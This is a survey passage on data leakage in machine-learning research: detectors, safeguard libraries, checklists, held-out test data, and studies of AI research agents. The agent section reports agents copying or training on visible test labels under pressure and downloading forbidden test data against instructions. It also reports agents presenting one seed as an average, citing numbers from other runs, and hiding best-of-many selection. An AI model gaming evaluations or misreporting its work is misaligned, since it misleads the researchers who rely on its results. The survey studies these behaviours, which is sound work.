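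The analysis approximates because no program can try every possible input. For each table, it records which rows of which file the table may contain, and marks the table as tainted if an operation such as scaling or averaging has mixed its rows. It raises a warning if the training and test data may share rows, or if they come from the same file and either is tainted. Urban and colleagues proved that, for programs in a small model language, this method misses no leak of this kind. Their working version covers only part of Python, so the guarantee does not fully apply to it.

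They ran it on 2,111 notebooks from four Kaggle competitions, and four data scientists at Microsoft checked the warnings. Of the 27 warnings, 25 were correct (93% precision). Fifteen of these involved training and test data that shared rows. In one notebook, the author used `[:split+1]` for training and `[split:end]` for testing, which puts one row in both. Yang and colleagues' analysis would miss this mistake because it assumes that slices of the same table do not overlap. They judged such overlaps too rare to justify the extra computing.

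The 25 leaks came from no more than 16 notebooks, under 1% of the total. On two other Kaggle competitions, Yang and colleagues' analysis found preprocessing leakage in more than 55% of notebooks. The competitions differ, but a gap this wide probably comes mostly from what each analysis counts as leakage. Urban and colleagues' experts reviewed only the warnings, so nobody knows how many leaks their analysis missed.

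### Detectors that learn from examples

Hand-written rules have to be extended for every new library. In *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, Alturayeif and Hassine tried to learn the rules from examples instead. They labeled 1,904 snippets of code from Kaggle, 115 of which had a leak, and trained CodeBERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of code, to recognize the leaky ones. They also gave the task to a GPT model, using a prompt that described data leakage, with or without a few examples.

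| Detector | Share of warnings that were right | Share of leaks found |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, trained on all 1,523 training snippets | 83% | 64% |
| CodeBERT, trained on about 700 snippets chosen for labeling by the model | 86% | 70% |
| GPT, no examples | 6% | 38% |
| GPT, three examples | 19% | 52% |
| GPT, five examples | 10% | 66% |

About 6% of the snippets had a leak, so about 6% of random warnings would also be correct. The GPT model without examples therefore did no better than chance. Alturayeif and Hassine cite a 2023 release for this model, and current models are much better at reading code, so these figures are a poor guide to what a language model could do now.

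The CodeBERT figures are also uncertain. The test set apparently had only 25 leaky snippets, so one more detection would raise the share found by four percentage points. In the second row, training ended when the score stopped improving. Alturayeif and Hassine state that the test set played no part in any decision, but they describe only a training set and a test set, so it is unclear which data that score came from.

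A more basic limit is that each snippet is a single block of code. A scaler in one block and a split in another would each look harmless alone, and the long distances that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that such separation is common.

### From a research program to a tool people use

Yang and colleagues' program runs from the command line. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) built it into PyCharm, a popular Python editor, and added buttons that propose a repair. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did the same for notebooks in Visual Studio Code and also lets users ask an AI assistant for the repair. Neither team measured accuracy again, because both tools use Yang and colleagues' detection. In small evaluations, each team tried its tool on 31 files, with eight volunteers for the first version and three students for the second.

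Users need to check the automatic repairs. For multi-test leakage, the first version renames the reused variable, for example from `X_test` to `X_test_0`, and adds a note telling the user to load new data into it. If the user loads the same rows under the new name, the leak remains and the analysis may no longer detect it. AlOmar and colleagues call the repairs skeletons that the user has to complete. The second version's printed repair for preprocessing leakage moves the split to the top of the program, where it splits a table that no longer exists.

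None of these detectors checks for missing seeds. They also cannot find group leakage, temporal leakage or illegitimate features, because the code does not show what the data mean. They can detect repeated testing only if the repeated tests are still in the file, so they miss it when someone edits one notebook cell and reruns it 50 times against the test set.

### Do a project's own checks notice a changed experiment?

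Many research projects come with tests or example scripts that show whether the code works. Shulepov (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, measured whether these checks detect changes that can alter a result. He made one small change at a time to code from machine-learning research projects and ran an existing check from the same project. He chose the projects, changes and checks before seeing any outcome.

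The four kinds of change were adding one to the random seed, allowing a newer version of a package than the one specified, turning off the option that keeps class proportions the same in the training and test sets, and adding one to the number of cross-validation folds.

The code ran at the first attempt in only 13 of 39 planned cases, and repairs to the software environment raised this to 24. In one of these, the loosened package setting installed the same version as before, so nothing had changed. The projects' checks detected two of the changes in the other 23 cases, or 8.7%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%.

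Shulepov breaks down the 15 cases in the main batch by type. The other eight came from an earlier trial batch, in which the checks detected nothing.

| Change | Cases | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 5 | 0 |
| Package version | 3 | 2 |
| Class proportions in the split | 4 | 0 |
| Number of folds | 3 | 0 |

Both detections came from checks that pass whenever the program finishes without an error. The newer package evidently made the program fail, so neither check examined a result.

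Not every miss is a fault in the check. A good test of a function should pass with any seed, and Shulepov stresses that a missed change does not make a project irreproducible. He also ran only one check per project, so another might have noticed. The more telling figure concerns the type of check. Of the 29 projects in the main batch, 22 had checks that passed if the program finished, and seven had checks with explicit conditions. None compared a score with a stored value or a minimum. A project could add such a check in two lines:

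```python
score = run_experiment(seed=0)
assert abs(score - 0.812) < 0.002   # the published score
```

A test that checks whether a program's score stays within a set tolerance of an earlier score would catch many changes to the split or the seed, but only those that move the score by more than the tolerance. It would not catch leakage, because a leaky program passes as long as it keeps producing the same wrong score.

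### Software that refuses a leaky step

A detector gives a warning that the researcher can ignore. Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, describes a library for Python and R that stops with an error instead. It has eight operations, and most of them accept only data that have come through the library's own split:

```python
s = ml.split(df, target="y", seed=42)
for name in ["logistic", "rf"]:
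    model = ml.fit(s.train, "y", algorithm=name, seed=42)
    print(name, ml.evaluate(model, s.valid))   # allowed any number of times

best = ml.fit(s.dev, "y", algorithm="rf", seed=42)
ml.assess(best, test=s.test)                   # allowed once
ml.assess(best, test=s.test)                   # stops with an error
```

When the program calls `split`, the library computes a fingerprint from the contents of each part and stores it with the label "train", "valid" or "test". (`s.dev` combines the training and validation rows.) Each later operation looks up the fingerprint of the data it receives. `fit` rejects test rows and unrecognized tables, `evaluate` rejects test rows, and `assess` accepts each test set only once. By default, the library also fits scaling and similar steps within each fold. Ordinary scikit-learn has no such restrictions, so a program can score models on the test set any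 number of times.

Roth acknowledges three ways to get around the library's checks. Restarting the session clears the library's record of which test sets the program has used. Splitting the same data again with a new seed produces a test set with a new fingerprint, so a program can test a model, split again and test another model. A user can also turn the checks off with one setting.

The most serious gap is that the library cannot detect changes made to the data before `split`. Roth lists feature selection before the split among the workflows that the library rejects, but concedes that it misses changes made by hand at that stage. A researcher could use scikit-learn to pick the 100 best genes from all the patients, pass the smaller table to `split`, and get no error. That is the textbook mistake that produced a 3% error rate from pure noise. The library does offer splits by group and by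 time, but the researcher has to request them.

Nobody has yet tested whether people who use the library make fewer errors. Roth proposes giving one group of students the library and another group scikit-learn, then comparing how often their code has data leakage. Roth estimates that 25 students per group would be enough, and accepts that the library might make no practical difference.

### Auditing a finished model

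Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, combines prevention with an audit. This R package can keep each patient, laboratory batch or study on one side of the split, or keep the rows in time order, and it fits preparation steps inside each fold. Once a model is finished, the package runs four kinds of check on it:

- It shuffles the labels many times to see whether the model's score is better than chance.
- It tests whether the folds line up with batches or studies.
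- It looks for columns that predict the outcome suspiciously well.
- It searches for pairs of nearly identical rows.

Korkmaz tested the first check on 9,000 simulated datasets. Some had a real pattern linking the features to the outcome and some did not. Each kind of leak consisted of an added column, such as the average outcome of each patient's records. The table shows how often the check reported a score better than chance:

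| Added column | No real pattern, 100 rows | No real pattern, 1,000 rows | Real pattern, 100 rows | Real pattern, 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 6% | 57% | 100% |
| Average outcome of each patient | 85% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Average outcome of each batch | 89% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Outcome with some noise added | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A later value of a measurement | 9% | 6% | 65% | 100% |

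When the data contain no real pattern, the check detects three of the four leaks well. The fourth carries no information about the outcome in those datasets, so there is nothing to detect. With a real pattern and 1,000 rows, the check reports a leak every time, even for a model without one, because it measures whether predictions are better than chance, and a useful model's predictions are too. Korkmaz explains this and therefore combines the check with the others.

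The search for suspicious columns flagged the noisy copy of the outcome in every simulated dataset but missed all the other leaks. In a case study, Korkmaz planted a noisier copy of the outcome in gene data from 2,015 ovarian cancer samples. The copy scored 0.54, well under the 0.9 needed for a warning, although the planted columns together raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.810. A second check, which looks at all the columns jointly, did react to them, but in the simulations it also reacted to clean data whenever a real pattern was present.

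The search for near duplicates, by contrast, probably flags too much. It found 21,435 pairs split between training and test data even when Korkmaz held out whole studies. That is about 21 pairs per sample, so most are probably similar tumors rather than repeated samples. Someone who knows the data has to review what an audit like this flags and decide which findings matter.

### Asking authors to justify their design

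Reporting tools cover problems that code analysis cannot detect. In their 2023 article, Kapoor and Narayanan proposed the model info sheet, a form that authors fill in and publish with their paper. A group of 19 researchers in several fields wrote REFORMS, a longer checklist. In 2025, Karel Moons and colleagues published PROBAST+AI, which updates a 2019 tool for judging medical prediction models. Its questions are for reviewers and others assessing a study, but authors can also use them while planning.

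| Tool | Who fills it in | What needs justifying |
|---|---|---|
| Model info sheet | Authors | That the training and test data are separate at every step; that each feature is legitimate; that the test set matches the population in the claim |
| REFORMS | Authors | 32 items in eight groups. On leakage: that preparation and modeling used only training data, how the team handled duplicates and related rows, and that each feature is legitimate. Other items cover code, data quality and uncertainty |
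| PROBAST+AI | Reviewers and other assessors | 16 questions on how a team developed a model and 18 on how it evaluated it, covering participants, predictors, outcome and analysis |

The requirement to justify each feature most directly addresses illegitimate features. The Maine team would have had to explain in writing why lisinopril was a fair input for predicting hypertension. Writing the explanation might have made the team notice the problem, and a reader who knew that lisinopril treats hypertension could have objected before publication.

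These tools depend on authors knowing what their code does. The civil-war researchers who filled in missing values in their training and test data together apparently did not realize that this leaked the outcome, so they could have stated in good faith that the two sets were separate.

There is little evidence that checklists change practice. The neuroimaging review that found little leakage covered papers published after two checklist updates, but it did not include earlier papers for comparison.

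The evidence against checklists is no stronger. Roth argues that REFORMS and PROBAST+AI did not keep leaked results out of meta-analyses, and cites van de Mortel and van Wingen's critique of the meta-analysis on depression treatment. But that meta-analysis appeared in 2024, and PROBAST+AI did not exist when its studies were chosen. REFORMS dates from 2023, so few of the studies could have used it. The case shows that leaked results reached a meta-analysis, but not how well the checklists work once journals require them.

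A fair test would have reviewers check the code of papers with and without a completed checklist and compare how much leakage they find. Checklists may help only modestly, because the tutorials that received warnings suggest that people who know the rules still break them. However, a checklist requires an author to apply the rule to a particular dataset and sign the answer, which a tutorial does not.

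### Test data that the team never sees

The surest protection against several of these errors is to keep the test data away from the people who build the model. Yang and colleagues describe a way to do this when one organization pays another to develop a model. The client keeps the test data, and an outside evaluator runs the finished model on them once. Even careless or dishonest developers then cannot use the test data to scale, oversample, select features or pick the model that scores best.

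The evaluator must understand the data well enough to split them properly, for example by patient. It must also run the model itself, because sending out the test rows would reveal them. And it cannot keep reporting scores, because developers would start to tune their models to the results.

Many Kaggle competitions withhold the test labels but give participants the test rows, so that the organizer doesn't have to run strangers' code. This leaves room for preprocessing leakage, which appeared in about 56% of 670 notebooks from two such competitions. The share was the same in the most popular notebooks as in the most recent. Participants commonly joined the training and test files before preparing the data. The rules allow this and it may raise their score, but doing the same in a scientific study would be an error.

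Withholding the data does less about illegitimate features and group leakage. If the Maine records had gone to an outside evaluator, the test patients would still have had prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs, and the inflated AUC would have looked independently confirmed. The table compares the approaches, error by error:

| Error | Code analysis | Library that refuses | Checklist | Test data held by others |
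|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation on all rows | Often found | Refused if done inside the library | Found if the author realizes it | Prevented |
| Choosing a model by its test score | Found if all the tests are in one file | Refused within one session | Found if the author discloses it | Prevented if the evaluator reports once |
| One patient on both sides | Missed | Prevented if the researcher asks for a split by patient | Author must address it | Prevented if the evaluator splits by patient |
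| Illegitimate feature | Missed | Missed | Author must justify each feature | Missed if the held data have the same column |
| One lucky seed | Missed | Missed | REFORMS asks for uncertainty | Best seed cannot be picked by test score, but the spread stays unknown |

Cost is the main obstacle to outside testing. In most scientific studies, the team that builds the model also collected the data, so no outsider has data that the team has not seen. Someone else would have to gather new cases, which Yang and colleagues say is often infeasible or too expensive because it may mean repeating the work that gave the team its expertise. They suggest a tool like their own analysis as a practical substitute when teams and readers trust each other.

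## Do AI systems that write research code make the same errors?

Most of the safeguards above assume that a person wrote the code and can explain it, but AI agents now write and run much research code. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can edit files, run experiments, read the results and try again without a person approving each step. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often read an agent's report without seeing the code, logs or intermediate files behind it. These readers have little chance of noticing if the test score is wrong.

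An AI agent may repeat bad practices from the human code in its training data. It may also use the test labels because that is the quickest way to get the requested score. Researchers have good measurements of how agents use test labels, but very little evidence about whether they repeat bad practices from their training data.

### Using the test labels to raise the score

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment. Its benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 machine-learning tasks from public datasets of tables, text and images. Each task has training rows, evaluation rows whose labels are in the agent's workspace, and rows hidden from the agent. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the score on the evaluation rows and asked for a higher one. Thirteen models tried each task three times, for a total of 1,326 runs.

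In 403 runs (30%), the agent used the visible labels as a shortcut at least once. This happened in all 34 tasks and with 12 of the 13 models. The paper's conclusion gives the total as 462, but only 403 fits the rates it reports for each family of models:

| Models | Runs | Runs with a shortcut | Most common shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four GPT models (OpenAI) | 408 | 61% | Copying the labels into the predictions |
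| Five Claude models (Anthropic) | 510 | 27% | Training on the evaluation rows |
| DeepSeek R1 and three Llama models | 408 | About 4% | Not given |

Copying the answers into the predictions is hard to do by accident, unlike training on test rows. Tuning settings on the evaluation rows, a common human mistake, appeared in only 9.6% of the rounds with a shortcut. However, even an agent that never opened the labels would do some test-set selection, because it had up to 30 attempts at the same score.

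In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 a small table of census data, five times each. All ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the visible rows, while accuracy on the hidden rows stayed near 81%.

In the main experiment, a language model labeled which rounds contained a shortcut. It agreed with human labelers on 197 of 214 rounds. It missed 15 shortcuts and wrongly flagged two other rounds, so the true number of runs with a shortcut is probably higher than 403.

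Stronger models took shortcuts more often. The rank correlation between a model's performance on the hidden rows and its shortcut rate was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30. GPT-5.4 took a shortcut in 97% of its runs. But the 13 models come from only four families, so part of the correlation may reflect how each company trains its models.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference in a smaller test of four models on three tasks, with 12 runs per wording. With the default instructions, the agent took a shortcut in all 12 runs. When the instructions described the labels as part of a held-out test set, it took a shortcut in nine runs. When they explicitly banned using the labels for training, tuning, calibration or direct prediction, it did so in only one (8.3%). With so few runs, the true rate under the ban could be anywhere from under 1% to 38%, but the fall from 12 to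 one is too large to be due to chance.

The milder wording failed partly because it left room for interpretation. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not train on the labels but still copied them into its predictions, scoring 1.00 on the visible rows and 0.01 on the hidden ones. Tone also mattered, though shortcuts did not increase steadily with pressure. By the fifth round, agents had taken a shortcut in three of 12 runs with polite requests, nine with insistent ones and five with abusive ones.

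Agents have also reached test data without a simulated user pushing them. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) report in *DiscoveryAgent* that their own research agent downloaded the test data for a protein benchmark after they had told it not to. They restored the project to an earlier point, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the work. They also had to exclude a rival system, Kosmos, from the comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels from the internet. These two incidents don't establish how often this happens, but the first shows that an instruction alone does not always keep test data out.

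*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents that optimize AI systems, found related behavior. When agents departed from standard techniques, they more often exploited a loophole in the evaluation than produced a new method that worked. The study classified only three of the 252 solutions it analyzed as new methods.

### Choosing columns that give away the answer

The models in AgentPressureBench date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones have replaced them. The clearest result on a late-2026 model concerns illegitimate features. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, had agents build models that predict death in hospital. The available columns included length of stay, procedures and diagnoses made after admission, none of which a doctor would know when the patient arrives. They counted how many of ten runs used at least one such column:

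| Model | Month of test | No instruction about timing | Told to predict at admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-chat | August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek Flash | September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The newer models followed the instruction, but without it they made the same mistake as the teams that predicted hospital deaths from billing codes. Ten runs without the error are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 31%. Bao and colleagues lack the full logs of the August runs, so the September results are better evidence. Claude Fable 5.1 used no leaking column with or without the instruction, but Bao and colleagues tested it in a chat session instead of the programmed setup.

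Bao and colleagues found the same error without a language model. Forward selection, a simple procedure that repeatedly adds whichever column raises the validation score most, also chose the leaking columns. Renaming the columns did not change what the agents chose, and a filter that looked for suspicious names failed.

The leak was also easy to miss because it barely changed the AUC, the usual measure. It greatly raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive when the outcome is rare. For one leaky model on simulated records, that area was 0.45 with the leaking columns and 0.27 without them.

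The successful method was a program that traced each column to its source and checked whether the source existed at the time of prediction. It rejected any column of unknown origin. When the program listed the offending columns, the agent removed them and built a model about as good as one designed by hand, with areas of 0.269 and 0.261. The program depends on Bao and colleagues' records of when each value becomes available, which clinical experts have not yet checked.

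In the clinical prediction tasks in *HealthAgentBench* (2026), the agent gets labeled training data and unlabeled test rows. A separate program holds the test outcomes, so the agent cannot use them. The rules also forbid using patient identifiers to predict. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 passed all five tasks on the first attempt, so the best current agents can build models that hold up on unseen patients. The result does not show what the same agents would do if the outcomes were in their workspace.

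### Habits from human code

Preparing data before the split is the error that agents are most likely to have learned from people, but the evidence on it is informal. *SEMPIPES* (Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter, 2026) lists data leakage among the common problems of systems that generate whole analysis pipelines, but gives no rate. It mentions the problem as a reason for building its own software, in which a language model writes individual data-preparation steps. Developers have mostly tested the whole-pipeline systems on Kaggle tasks, and an agent that imitates public Kaggle notebooks could copy many leaks from them.

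Kumar, Lones and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence while preparing a test for *Navigating Pitfalls*. They asked Google's Gemini to solve student exercises, without requesting mistakes, and most of the programs contained the mistake they were looking for. This result doesn't give an error rate either, because they chose exercises to suit each mistake, asked again when a program was correct, and sometimes inserted the mistake themselves.

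### What agents report

Agents can also run an experiment properly but describe it wrongly. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three agents wrote 117 computer science papers with little guidance. An automated reviewer scored each paper from the manuscript alone, and then the three agents reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs. Two of the researchers also compared each paper with its files.

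| Agent | Score, manuscript only | Score, with code and logs | Paper did not match its files | Experiments too limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

Judged on the manuscript alone, Claude Code's papers did as well as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, which scored 5.42 on a scale of 0 to 10. When the code and logs were assessed too, almost all the papers fell below the acceptance threshold, and Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 117 good enough for a top venue.

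The drop in scores can't be attributed to seeing the code alone, because the reviewers and their guidelines also changed. The manuscript-only reviewer also barely distinguished accepted human papers, which averaged 5.59, from rejected ones, which averaged 5.34. The mismatches between papers and files are stronger evidence, because anyone can check a reported number against the output. The last column combines comparisons that used only one random seed with papers that used one small dataset or one model size, so it does not show how often agents relied on a single seed.

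Newer models made fewer such mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalyzed the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open problems in the computational and physical sciences. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed an integrity check, 11 of them by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra was also the official judge. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the papers and passed 12, compared with GPT-6 Astra's six, but it also rated the papers by OpenAI's models the most reliable.

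The judge almost never found leakage of test data. This is encouraging, but many problems in quantum computing or plasma physics may not involve a test set, and a judge that reads the code can still miss a leak. Most failures were mismatches between what the paper reported and what the agent had done. One paper reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. Human labelers found 53 numbers that lacked the support claimed for them, and 47 of these were in the agent's files but came from another experiment, measure or run. In some cases, the agent had reported the result of one seed as the average over several.

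Alfaqeeh and colleagues also summarize a case of picking the best run in InnovationEval, a 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed this only in passing or not at all. The agents' transcripts show that they had recognized the practice. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluator removed the selection that went beyond the task.

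Prime Intellect, an AI company, has agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Under its rules, a record counts only if the mean validation loss (the average error on validation data) is below 3.28 and meets a significance threshold. This makes a single lucky run less likely to count, but the agents still select their changes using the same validation data.

Outsiders often cannot check the results of AI research systems. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. They counted seeds and records together, so the share that released seeds could be lower.

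### Can language models find the errors?

A model that recognizes these mistakes could review code written by people or by other agents. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 20 short programs, each containing one common mistake. They asked three open models and GitHub Copilot, which used GPT-4, to list the problems in each program, repeating the request five times or more. The models found between 30% and 50% of the mistakes on average. These are the results for the errors covered earlier:

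| Mistake in the program | Copilot (GPT-4) | Average of three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing several models on the test set | 100% | 85% |
| No test set | 100% | 73% |
| Shuffling a time series | 100% | 25% |
| Scaling before the split | 100% | 8% |
| Tuning without nested cross-validation | 0% | 8% |
| Selecting features before the split | 0% | 4% |
| Augmenting the data before the split | 0% | 4% |
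| One person's records on both sides | 0% | 3% |

Copilot caught the scaling error, which is usually harmless, but missed the feature-selection error, which can be far worse. Kumar and colleagues tested each mistake with only one program, and Copilot gave the same verdict all five times, so each of its figures amounts to a single result. They did not count false alarms. All four models are now out of date, so the table is a poor guide to what a late-2026 model would find.

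Queen and colleagues tested how well newer models audit a finished project. Their research agent records every step, and an audit agent can search these records to answer a scientist's questions. They took 50 claims from a report and altered 25 to exaggerate the results. An audit agent using GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965 when it had the full records and 0.268 when it had only the report.

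They then inserted errors into a paper and gave eight people an hour to find them. Four had the paper and code, and four also had the records and an audit agent. The group with the agent found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the others. The groups are very small, and the experiment does not separate the benefit of the agent from that of the records. The group with the agent reported 33 problems, of which only 14 matched an inserted error, though some of the other 19 may have been real. One participant noticed that the agent had raised a false alarm and got it to withdraw the claim.

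The inserted errors were false statements about results, so the experiment does not show whether audit agents would find leakage, but one case from the test with altered claims suggests that they can miss it. One report was missing its warning that the same validation set was used both to choose the model and to measure its performance. All three auditors overlooked the change, although the evidence was in the records, scattered across separate experiments.

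Agents sometimes recognize a weakness in their work but don't fix it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a human expert criticized an agent's paper because the traits it tested appeared hand-picked. The agent had already used the word "hand-picked" in its final review of its own work.

### Which errors researchers have measured in agents

| Error | Evidence from agents' own work | Newest models tested |
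|---|---|---|
| Training on test rows or copying test labels | Rates from 1,326 runs | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Illegitimate features | Rates from ten runs per condition | GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek Flash |
| Reporting the best of many runs | Cases, without a comparable rate | Agents of 2026 |
| One seed, or no measure of spread | Counted only together with other weaknesses | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |
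| Oversampling, selecting features or encoding before the split | Informal remarks | Not specified |
| Group leakage | No rate | None |
| Shuffling data that have a time order | No rate | None |

The gaps include oversampling before the split and group leakage, which caused some of the most inflated results in research by people. Existing methods could close these gaps. Researchers could give agents a table with several records per patient, ask for a model that works on new patients, and count how many agents split the data by patient without a reminder. Yang and colleagues' program for checking notebooks could count preparation errors in the same code. A fair comparison would also require people to do the same tasks, because the error rates in published papers come from different data and from researchers who knew that reviewers would read their work.
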